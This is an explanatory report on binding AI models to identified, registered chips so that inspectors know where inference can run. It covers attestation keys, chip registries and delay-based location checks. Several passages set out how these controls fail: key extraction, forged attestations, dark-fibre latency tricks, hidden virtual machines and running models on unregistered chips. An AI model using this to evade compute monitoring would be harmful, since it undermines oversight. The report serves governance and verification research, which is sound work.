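# Tying AI models to identified chips in order to know where inference happens

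## Inference, AI chips and why the place of use is hard to know

Tying an AI model to identified chips means making it able to run only on specific processors listed in advance. Anyone who has the list and knows where each processor is then knows every place the model can run. No country has such an arrangement in force, although several of its parts exist. The reasons for wanting one come from how models run and from the differences between tracking software and tracking hardware.

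### Training and inference

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Developers set these weights through training. They start with random numbers, feed in enormous amounts of text and other data, and have a computer repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve the model's predictions. Training a large model takes weeks or months on many thousands of processors working in sync.

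Inference means using the finished model. When someone types a question, a computer runs it through the weights and produces a token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The computer repeats this step for each new token until the answer is complete.

Training is one very large computation and inference is many small ones, but their totals can be similar. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training data, and inference takes about two per weight for each token of output. For a model with a trillion weights, all active for every token, training on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁵, one thirty-billionth as much. Inference therefore matches training after thirty billion answers, or thirty each for a billion people, which is roughly the number of users OpenAI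 serves according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half for inference.

Training is one huge job that a developer has to coordinate, while inference splits into billions of small jobs. Each can run wherever there is a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips. The person running it does not need the training data, the developer's staff or, as a technical matter, the developer's permission.

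The number of chips needed depends mostly on memory. At one byte per weight, the trillion-weight model takes up one terabyte. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen are just enough to hold the model, and a working service needs some more memory for the conversations in progress. At half a byte per weight, a format now in common use, the model fits in one standard server with eight H100s. At their release price, those eight chips cost about $270,000, which is a lot for a private person but very little for a company, a criminal group with good revenues or a state.

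### Why weights are hard to follow

A terabyte of model weights fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, and over a ten-gigabit connection it can cross a border in under a quarter of an hour. Copying leaves the original unchanged, and the copy works just as well. The copy has no serial number and sends no signal when someone loads it onto a server in another country. The network where the theft or transfer took place may have logs, but they don't record the copies that people later make from that copy.

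Some developers respond by keeping the weights to themselves. Their customers send questions over the internet to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and receive answers without ever getting the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models this way. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These models are usually called "open-weight" rather than "open source", since the training data and training code may stay private. Once the weights are published, the developer has no way to compile a list of the places where the model runs.

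Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months since the start of the year. For cyber capabilities alone, an October 2026 comparison in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the strongest open model. If those lags hold, then within a year a model whose location is unknown will be able to do much of what a closed model can do today.

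### Why chips are easier to follow

Chips are easier to count. An AI chip is a processor built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that training and inference require; the main examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that an H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022 and that a single chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. A few chips fit in an office cupboard, but a hundred thousand need a building with its own power supply and cooling, which is why most of them are in data centres.

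AI chips also come from very few places. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most complex machines TSMC depends on. The notable exception is Huawei, whose Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is fairly hard to remove, according to an early proposal for a registry of chips and their owners, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them need hardly affect anyone else.

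Epoch AI's overview, updated on 18 November 2026, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. The estimates draw on financial reports, analysts and the press because the companies do not consistently disclose their sales. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the figure, most uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two. The database covers chips delivered to customers, including those not yet switched on, but it leaves out smaller designers and does not subtract chips taken out of service. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, newly sold computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026.

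Chips differ greatly in power, so comparisons of who holds them usually use "H100-equivalents", the number of operations a chip can perform per second divided by the figure for an H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

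Ownership doesn't show where the chips are, though, because an American company may well build data centers in Malaysia or Norway. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to make a rougher estimate of location, which put 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

A fairly small number of companies could report where most of the world's chips are if they were required to. The rest are harder to locate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, which suggests how hard it is to track a chip once its holder wants to hide it. This difficulty has led to recent interest in location verification,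 meaning ways of checking where a chip is without taking its holder's word. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, assesses location verification as a tool of export control.

### Compute governance, from training to inference

Compute governance is the use of chips to control AI, where "compute" means computing power. Chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, which spread at almost no cost, because a chip is in one place at a time and its owner can keep others from using it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists the properties that made compute attractive as a proxy for an AI system's capabilities: people can measure it, detect it and deny it to others, and it has few suppliers.

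Policy focused first on training runs because a large run needs thousands of chips at once, only a handful of companies can pay for one, and it takes place before anybody has used the model. More training compute had also fairly consistently produced more capable models, so regulators could sort models by the amount of compute used to train them. The EU AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order of 2023, which the next administration revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶. The trillion-weight model in the example above would have exceeded the EU threshold but not the American one.

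"Compute governance, as currently practised, is a governance of training," according to *Beyond Training* (2026), which argues that training-compute thresholds still work for a first sorting but are no longer enough to support a whole system of rules. One reason is that developers can now make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. This sometimes takes nearly as much compute as a small training run. Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability, since a small model that learns from a larger one can keep much of the larger model's performance without a comparable training run of its own. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests measuring a system by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training compute and its inference compute. This measure is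 crude and would depend heavily on the choice of weights, but a regulator who counts only training compute would leave out one of its two terms.

AI models are also used a great deal, and much of this use now comes from agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent may run inference for hours, whereas a chatbot is idle between questions. Anything an agent does in the world, helpful or harmful, it does during inference. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for inference by agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold. Demand appears to be growing much faster than supply, as *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found for tokens of all kinds.

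Theft is perhaps the clearest case. Someone who steals a model's weights does not need to train anything, so no training threshold or reporting duty applies to them. Inference is the only remaining step that requires a large physical object. The same is true of someone who lawfully downloads open weights and then uses them unlawfully.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, found that most hardware governance mechanisms were designed to monitor or limit training, and that nobody had yet produced a comprehensive framework for inference. Software that classifies workloads can currently distinguish training from inference by the pattern of computation, but this only shows that a chip is running some model, not which one.

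### Chips without models, models without places

Knowing where chips are does not show which model they run, and knowing that a model exists does not show where it runs.

A regulator with a perfect register of the street addresses of all 20 million chips still would not know which models they were running, because the same server can answer questions with one model in the morning and another in the afternoon. The owner's name is also a poor guide, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The big clouds also offer open-weight models to their customers, and Google and Meta use part of their capacity to recommend posts and place advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced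 developers together probably used less than half. Many other users accounted for the rest, and there is very little public data on which models they run.

In practice the register is far from perfect. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, one of the most detailed public sources, tracks only who owns chips, not where they are. The companion map of large data centres covers a minority of the estimated stock of chips.

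Starting from the model does not help much in finding where inference happens. The developer of a closed model knows which cloud companies it has contracts with and could in principle find out which buildings they use, but a government or a rival has to rely on what the developer tells them. A user cannot tell from an answer whether it came from Virginia or Singapore. The developer of an open-weight model knows no more than anyone else about where it runs. If someone has stolen the weights, only the people running the model know where it is, and they have a strong reason to hide it.

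## The argument from permitted chips to known locations

Tying a model to listed chips, or binding it, would close the gap between chips and models. Binding can make the model unusable on all other chips, or only much less usable. The list is the model's permitted set, and a bound model is one whose usable weights exist only in this protected form. Call the model M and its permitted set S. The argument then has three premises, about binding, identity and location:

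1. M gives useful output only on chips in S.
2. An inspector can tell each chip in S apart from every other chip.
3. The inspector knows where each chip in S is, and keeps that knowledge up to date.

It follows that all inference with M happens at places the inspector knows. The inspector could be the developer, say, or a foreign government.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But the conclusion only identifies where M can run, because a listed chip may well be idle or running another model. If the permitted chips are spread over forty data centres and only three of those centres are serving M this afternoon, the inspector learns the forty locations but not which three are serving M.

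What counts as "useful" depends on which uses the inspector is worried about, and this can also affect whether the binding premise is true. For example, a binding method might leave M running at a hundredth of its normal speed on other chips. That would make M too slow for a thief who wants to sell access to it, but it might not bother one who only needs answers to a dozen questions.

### What goes wrong when a premise fails

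If someone extracts a plain copy of the weights, binding fails and M can run on any chips with enough memory. The inspector's map of S is still correct, but the copy may be running anywhere. The extraction doesn't change the map, so the inspector may go on using it to locate M for years.

If identification fails, one chip can pass for another. A chip identifies itself by signing messages with a secret number, its private key. O'Gara and colleagues stress that this key must be stored only in the chip's trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot read, because anyone with a copy can forge the chip's statements. A machine in Virginia with a copied key could answer the inspector's questions while the real chip worked somewhere else, so the inspector would count the right number of chips but have the wrong address for one of them. The manufacturer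 could cheat even more easily. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that whoever can certify keys can in principle produce valid statements without a physical chip.

If location fails, the inspector knows which chips can run M but has lost track of some of them. Chips get sold, moved and scrapped, so a delivery address soon becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a registry that would track each chip from fabrication to destruction, and compares it to the accounting of nuclear material. Losing track of chips is the mildest of the three failures because the inspector still knows how many are missing.

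The premises may fail together. Suppose the developer encrypts the weights so that only a listed chip's private key can unlock them, and the chip uses the same key to prove its identity and answer location checks. Anyone who extracts that key can then decrypt the weights, impersonate the chip and fake its location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue for remote location checks. They also doubt that encrypting weights for particular chips would withstand physical attacks unless manufacturers hardened the chips substantially. Using a separate key for each job would help a little, but an attacker who can extract one key can probably extract the others.

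An inspector who loses track of one chip in ten thousand still knows where the others are. But if the key from just one of those chips leaked, someone could run the model on chips the inspector doesn't know about, at least in a simple design where each key unlocks the whole model.

All three premises are claims about what an opponent cannot do, so a premise can be true of a criminal gang and false of a government. Gloria Z observes that the usual opponent in commercial security is a dishonest operator who wants to cut corners, whereas under a treaty it is a state that holds the chips in its own buildings and perhaps has some leverage over their manufacturer. *Beyond Training* rates twenty mechanisms for governing inference and finds that fifteen build on technology already in commercial use, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

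### What the inspector gains

Without binding, an inspector has to check every capable chip in the world, including the smuggled ones, to show that M is not running in some unknown place. The total was already about 20 million chips at the end of 2025. Binding means the inspector has to check only S, which is 0.05% of that total if S has 10,000 chips.

Besides having a smaller number to check, an inspector with a list knows when the job is finished. An inspector searching the whole world could never know that, because a secret data centre is what the search would be most likely to miss. Under binding, a secret data centre full of unlisted chips could exist without affecting the conclusion about M.

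The argument also supports an approach that some researchers prefer for other reasons. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips, which have a narrow supply chain, rather than searching for hidden data centres, which may be hard to detect. *Summary* (2026), an account of their work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, repeats the recommendation and adds that many data centres don't train AI models.

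An invented example shows what happens when the location premise is only mostly true. Suppose M has 10,000 permitted chips, the inspector has located 9,800 of them, and each chip can produce at most 1,000 tokens per second. The most that the other 200 can produce in a day is

200 chips × 1,000 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 17 billion tokens.

That is 2% of what the whole permitted set could produce. The inspector knows there can't be more unaccounted-for tokens than that, but not where they come from or whether anyone is producing them. Without binding, the only limit is the capacity of all the world's chips.

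A developer checking its licence fees would probably consider 2% a small amount, but a government worried about cyberattacks might not. At 50 tokens per second for each agent, the 200 missing chips could keep 4,000 agents running around the clock. Gloria Z makes a similar point about training with a rough calculation. If the operator of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, hid 1% of their capacity, the hidden part would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI.

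The ceiling has to be calculated from the highest speed the chips could reach, not their average speed, and it has to be raised when someone writes faster software. It is valid only while the model stays bound to the chips. If someone in a laboratory is extracting the key from one of the 200 missing chips, 17 billion can't be relied on as a limit.

Gloria Z uses "completeness" for this kind of upper bound on an operator's undeclared computing resources. Her version is more demanding because it covers hidden work on known chips as well as unknown chips. She warns that an attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it has loaded, may cover only one deployment, and that the operator could start a second virtual machine on the same hardware with a different model or without monitoring. This gap is serious for many purposes, but it does not weaken the argument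 about location, because a hidden virtual machine running M would still be on a chip whose address the inspector already has.

### Three meanings of "all AI inference"

"All AI inference" may mean all use of one bound model, all use of every bound model, or all use of AI anywhere.

The argument so far covers one bound model. To cover every bound model, the inspector repeats it for each one and merges the lists of permitted chips. If one developer has bound its model to 10,000 chips and another has bound its model to 50,000, with 5,000 chips on both lists, there are 55,000 chips to locate. The inspector would not know which of the two models a shared chip was running, and an attacker who extracted a shared chip's key might unbind both models.

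The argument cannot show where all AI inference happens, however many models developers bind to chips, because people also run unbound models. Anyone can download open-weight models, and unprotected copies of other models may be in circulation.

An inspector could have nearly complete coverage of one model, meaning that almost all of its inference takes place on located chips in its permitted set, and still have very low coverage of AI as a whole. Based on Epoch AI's figures, if OpenAI had bound all its models to permitted chips and located every one of its chips at the end of 2025, at least 85% of the world's operational AI compute would still have been outside the arrangement. If the five best-resourced developers had all done the same, more than half would probably have been outside. These are not exact shares of inference, because some of this compute goes to training.

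Covering only a small share of the world's inference may not matter to someone worried about one particular model. If M is the only model that can do some dangerous thing, then knowing everywhere M runs means knowing everywhere anyone can use a model to do it. This stops being true once a model that isn't tied to identified chips can do the same thing.

### Chips that run only approved models

Binding limits which chips a model can run on. It is easily confused with the reverse restriction, in which a manufacturer limits which models a chip can run, but that gives different information.

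The clearest case is a chip with a model built into its circuits. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, Taalas's HC1 chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. Anyone who knows where an HC1 is therefore knows which model it runs, apart from some limited fine-tuning. But the same model also runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobbyist computer. Because the model isn't tied to the chip, knowing where every HC1 is would not reveal where else people use the model.

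Gloria Z considers hard-wired chips as a way to make forbidden uses physically impossible. She doubts they would meet the industry's needs, because developers release new models often and demand shifts between them, so operators want chips that can run anything.

Scher and Thiergart discuss a programmable version in which nearly all AI chips would contain a mechanism that lets them run only models approved by an international authority. This could amount to binding, since M would run only on S if the authority approved M for the chips in S and every other capable chip could not load it. But the restriction has to work on every chip outside S, including those that a hostile government owns. Encrypting the weights for the chips in S does not require any mechanism in other chips.

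The difficulty of covering nearly all chips depends on how many a model needs. Scher and Thiergart think the approach may be feasible, though very difficult, for a model that needs more than about 64 cutting-edge chips, and is probably infeasible for one that runs on consumer hardware. By the earlier calculation, a trillion-weight model can fit on eight H100s. However, a restriction on chips would also apply to open-weight models, whose weights nobody can encrypt after publication. Controlling nearly every chip may be the only technical way to cover all the AI in the world, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to provide some confidence rather than strong guarantees.

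### Proof that one output came from one chip

A proof of locality is evidence that a given output was computed on a specific chip, in a specific region and period. *Sealed computation towards low friction proof of locality* proposes producing this evidence by isolating the computation from the outside world while it runs and signing a record of when and where it ran.

Such a proof establishes that a computation happened at one site, but not that none happened elsewhere. Under the sealed-computation proposal, operators use the extra machinery only for the outputs they want to certify, and all other work runs as normal. An operator could present a million valid certificates from a data centre in Oregon without revealing that a second copy of the model had produced a billion uncertified answers at an undisclosed site.

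Individual records can support a negative claim if together they account for all of the chips' capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could show that it has not trained a model above some size. The developer would provide verified records of all the work done in its data centres and show that the recorded operations add up to the full capacity of the chips, leaving none for a secret training run. This works for chips that the verifier knows about. For unknown chips, the verifier needs either a complete register of the world's hardware or some reason to think that those chips can't run the model, which binding would provide.

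Proofs of locality can identify the chip that produced a given answer, which binding can't do. If the permitted chips are at known addresses in nine countries, binding does little to assure a hospital whose contract requires it to process patient data in Germany.

### A model split between two sites

Inference no longer always happens in one place, contrary to the assumption made so far. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and builds a working memory called the KV cache. In the second, called decode, it uses that memory to generate the answer token by token. Different chips suit the two stages, but operators have usually kept both in one building because the cache is so large. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports tests in which one eight-chip server running the model MiniMax-M2.5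 on prompts of 32,000 tokens produced cache at about 60 gigabits per second. MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with a newer design, produced less than 5 gigabits per second.

With caches that small, prefill and decode can run in different places. The Moonshot system sends long prompts to a separate prefill cluster, which passes the cache over ordinary Ethernet to another cluster for decode. In a case study with a trillion-weight model, this raised throughput by 54% over a conventional arrangement with one type of chip. *PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) can also split decode between two sites. Chips at the first site process the prompt and, if the cache is large, begin the answer while the cache travels to a distant data centre. Chips there write the rest, and a reader could not detect the switch from the answer.

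The argument still holds when inference is split between two sites. Both sites compute with the model's weights, so if the model is bound to permitted chips, both need those chips, and the inspector knows where all of them are. The answer then has two known locations instead of one. Splitting inference is a bigger problem for proofs of locality, because sealed computation works by preventing a machine from getting help from other machines, and split inference requires that help. Each site would presumably need to certify its own part.

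A different kind of split does cause a problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest, speculatively, that a country could run a small but essential part of a model, such as one layer, in an internationally monitored data centre and the rest wherever it liked. The model could not produce an answer without the monitored site, so the inspector would know roughly how much inference was taking place. But most of the chips could be in secret data centres. The arrangement would also fail if someone trained a substitute for the monitored part.

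The location argument therefore works only if the binding premise means that every chip that computes with M's weights is in S, not just that one of them is. Even then, unlisted chips could help a little, because some of the arithmetic in generating a token uses only the cache and no weights. They could take over that part and free the permitted chips for the rest. They could not run M by themselves, but they might raise the output of the 200 missing chips in the example somewhat above 17 billion tokens a day.

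### Where the idea comes from

The components existed before the argument did. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* presented a demonstration, built with the company Mithril Security, in which a model's owner could lease it to someone without trusting them with the weights. The model ran on the borrower's machine inside a protected enclave, which reported usage and let the owner switch the model off. The demonstration used Intel's general-purpose processors rather than AI chips, and its makers said it was not necessarily ready to deploy because of its performance and its vulnerability to some hardware attacks.

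OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) applied a similar idea to AI chips. If each GPU had its own cryptographic identity, a developer could encrypt weights for specific GPUs or groups of GPUs, making them "decryptable only by GPUs belonging to authorized parties". OpenAI wanted this to protect weights from theft. It described the technology as nascent and did not argue that it would reveal where a model runs. OpenAI's later statement on security for its work with foreign governments refers only in general terms to "hardware-backed security".

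Another version appeared that summer in *Memo* (2024), published on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website. It proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip checks that the chip's work complies with agreed rules. One possible rule is that weights must be encrypted so that only specific other flexHEG devices can use them. A follow-up, the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, states this requirement more briefly, saying that exported weights must be encrypted.

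The memo gives location almost the opposite role from the one it has in the argument. It presents as an advantage that flexHEG would remove the need for central chip registries, geolocation and even human inspections, and it lists provable geolocation only as an optional feature. If a chip reliably enforces the rules wherever it is, regulators have less reason to care about its location. But this holds only if even an expert with physical access has no technically viable way around the secure processor. An inspector who is less sure of that would want to know where the chip is, at least to check in person whether anyone has opened the case.

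Scher and Thiergart make the argument in a single sentence of their November 2024 report, in an appendix on how to know about every running copy of a model. They write that if only chips specified in advance can run a model, it becomes much easier to locate those chips and so to know where all the model's inference occurs. This seems to be the earliest published statement of the argument, although an earlier one could easily have gone unnoticed. No fuller treatment seems to have appeared since.

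Scher and Thiergart consider tying a model to particular chips less promising than keeping its weights inside a small number of closely monitored data centres, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from taking them out. Their preferred approach needs no new hardware, but a copy that did get out would run anywhere, whereas a thief who took a copy encrypted for particular chips would still need one of their keys.

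## How a chip is identified and located

A key that unlocks a bound model, or a second key stored beside it, can also prove which chip is responding. Every AI chip has a serial number, but anyone who has seen the number can print it on a sticker. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly deceived inspectors by setting up replicas that didn't work, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that were already in China (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

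A private key is harder to copy, because a chip can prove that it has the key without revealing it. The manufacturer puts the key into the chip at the factory, along with a matching public key that anyone may see. To test the chip, an inspector sends it a challenge, a random number that hasn't been used before. The chip uses its private key to produce a signature for the challenge, and the inspector uses the public key to check that the signature came from that private key. Nobody can work out the private key from the public key or old signatures in any practical amount of time. Because each challenge is new, a recorded signature can't be reused to pass a later test.

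The manufacturer issues a certificate for each chip, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to, say, H100 number 48,213. Without the certificate, an inspector would know only that some device has the key, and that device could be a laptop. An inspector who trusts the manufacturer's public key can use it to check the certificates of millions of chips. This makes the manufacturer's signing key a far more valuable target than the key of any single chip.

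Attestation also lets the inspector check the chip's firmware. As the chip starts up, it computes a short digest of the firmware it is loading, which changes if even one character of the firmware has been altered. It then signs the digest together with the challenge, and the inspector compares the digest with those of approved versions. This matters for location because a chip with altered firmware might sign on someone else's behalf. An operator could also try to reinstall an old version with a known flaw. The H100 appears to have some protection against that, but Scher and Thiergart think it is probably not secure enough and that new chips may be necessary. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have compromised protections of this general kind.

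An AI chip usually can't run the exchange by itself, so the server's CPU handles the network connection. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated, anonymous outline that shares its title with a better-known study, warns that the CPU should only pass on messages the AI chip has signed. If the CPU had a copy of the signing key, an inspector would be identifying and locating the CPU rather than the AI chip.

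Some cloud companies rent out chips without giving customers access to attestation. For these cases, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) replaces the key built into the chip with a fingerprint, a set of measurable physical features of the individual chip. The paper rates its guarantees as weaker than those of a built-in key. The customer doesn't have to trust the manufacturer's certificates, but the cloud company can refuse to run the test. Other researchers use such fingerprints to lock a model to its hardware.

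Serial numbers are still useful because they are quick to read. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use them for a first check and then request a signed attestation from powered-on chips. A replica with a convincing sticker would fail the second step.

### Chip registries

A signature shows which chip is answering, but the inspector also needs to know where that chip ought to be, which a chip registry would record. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that a registry might list each chip's identifier, its buyer and the place or country where the buyer uses it. Mobile phone networks use a comparable system. Each phone sends a unique number when it connects, which lets the network block phones reported stolen.

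The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, has only partial information about where chips are. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the licence applications and export filings it receives list quantities and end users, but they add up past shipments and don't show what is in a building today. Only data centres with a particular kind of advance approval have to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

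Resale makes it hard to keep a registry current. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, but others pass through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald want a registry to include re-exports from third countries, but they doubt that every reseller and foreign government would cooperate. A registry of only the chips allowed to run one model would be easier to maintain, because the developer could refuse to list a chip until its owner had agreed to report every move.

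### From a delay to a distance

The registry contains claims about where chips are, and the inspector needs some way to test them. Ping-based location verification, which IAPS calls delay-based, relies on the fact that no message travels faster than light. If an answer comes back quickly, the chip that signed it must be nearby. The inspector first sets up landmark servers at known places. A check then has four steps:

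1. A landmark notes the time and sends the chip a fresh challenge.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark notes the time of arrival and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip took 6 milliseconds, the message had at most 3 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is at most 900 km away. In glass fibre light covers only about 200 km in a millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 600 km. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* gives the general formula:

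r = ½ × ρ × κ × c

Here r is the greatest possible distance, ρ is the round-trip time, c is the speed of light and κ is the fraction of that speed at which the signal travels, about two thirds in fibre. A round-trip time of 6 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of ½ × 0.006 s × ⅔ × 300,000 km/s = 600 km.

| Round trip | Limit at the speed of light | Limit through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 45 km | 30 km |
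| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 6 ms | 900 km | 600 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit. Signing takes time, cables rarely run straight and busy routers delay messages, so a chip across the street from the landmark might also take 6 milliseconds to answer. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is, as does an operator who adds delay on purpose or sends the traffic through another country.

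A short delay is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a long delay proves almost nothing about where it is. If a landmark in Singapore receives an answer after 80 milliseconds, the chip could be in Europe or in the next room. The inspector can't conclude from a long delay that a chip has left the country, or that it is outside a forbidden one. So a chip must count as verified only when a landmark near its registered address gets a fast enough answer.

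Suppose the registry lists a chip as being in Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km away. An answer after 6 milliseconds places the chip within 600 km of Singapore if the signal went through fibre. That circle includes Kuala Lumpur, Singapore and part of Sumatra, so the chip may not be in Malaysia. The answer does rule out China, because Hainan, the large island at China's southern end, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and an answer from there would take 13 milliseconds even at the full speed of light.

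More landmarks narrow the area, because the chip has to be inside all of their circles. In the anonymous outline's scheme, each landmark measures the delay about twenty times and keeps the shortest result, which contains the least accidental delay.

### Whether a chip can look nearer than it is

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* states that a dishonest operator can only lengthen the delay. Avellar and Grunewald, like IAPS before them, warn that an operator could shorten it with dark fibre, unused cable available to rent for private traffic. These statements are compatible because they assume different ways of converting delays into distances.

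An inspector can convert a chip's response time into a maximum distance in two ways. One is to use the physical limit, as in the table. The other, which the outline proposes, is to measure how long messages actually take between landmarks at known places and draw a curve that covers about 95% of the results. This gives a smaller circle, because the ordinary internet is slower than a straight cable, but the circle may be too small. Suppose the curve converts 6 milliseconds into 350 km. An operator with a direct private line could answer in that time from 550 km away, which is outside the inspector's circle but within the physical limit of 600 km. The inspector has to choose between a tight estimate that a rich opponent may be able to beat and a loose one that is much safer.

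Even the loose limit holds only if the landmarks are honest and nobody has copied the keys. Avellar and Grunewald point out that someone who takes over a landmark can report any delay. The outline's scheme tolerates some fraction of dishonest landmarks by comparing results across landmarks. A copied key is worse, because the landmarks would then accurately measure the distance to the wrong machine.

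### Chips that move, go silent or are near a border

A ping shows where a chip is at one moment. If the inspector checks every Monday at noon, the owner could in theory use the chip somewhere else from Tuesday to Sunday. But a ping costs almost nothing once the landmarks exist, so the inspector could send one every hour at an unpredictable minute. It would be hard to switch off, transport and reconnect a rack of servers between two hourly checks. Pings may also reveal a move within the permitted circle. IAPS notes that a sudden change in a chip's usual delay can be a sign that someone has moved it. Changes in the network can also alter the delay, so under the outline the inspector would compare measurements over hours or days before treating a change as suspicious.

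A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the network can't respond to a location check. Avellar and Grunewald stress that the method would miss chips diverted between export and installation. This is a large gap, because smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. An inspector with a registry would eventually notice that a chip had never come online, but would not know where it had gone.

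A chip can also go silent for innocent reasons, such as hardware failure. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 permitted chips would replace 45 a year. If 200 chips went silent in the same month, more than four years' worth of normal replacements, the inspector would have good reason to visit.

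A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be sitting unused in a warehouse, or it may be running a model in a building with no outside network, because models can run without an internet connection. One remedy is to make chips stop working, or slow down, when they fail a location check. IAPS calls this region locking and compares it to printer cartridges that work in only one part of the world. A missing response would then be evidence that the chip is not in use. But a network failure could also stop a hospital's or a bank's AI services. The outline recommends such enforcement only after thorough testing, possibly with tamper-resistant hardware in future chips.

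Near a border, the circle can easily extend into the neighbouring country. Central Seoul is about 50 km from North Korea, so if signals travel at fibre speed, a chip there would have to respond to a landmark right beside it within half a millisecond, including signing time, to rule out North Korea. Taiwan is easier because the strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, which allows 1.3 milliseconds. The outline lists both places as needing especially dense landmarks.

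### Accuracy and the tests on H100 chips

Developers have tried the method on Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful prototype that they call rudimentary, and Transformer reports that a demonstration used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service as landmarks. This shows that a chip already in wide use can take part in a signed, timed exchange, and that the inspector may not need to build a new network. Neither account reports how far off the location estimates were.

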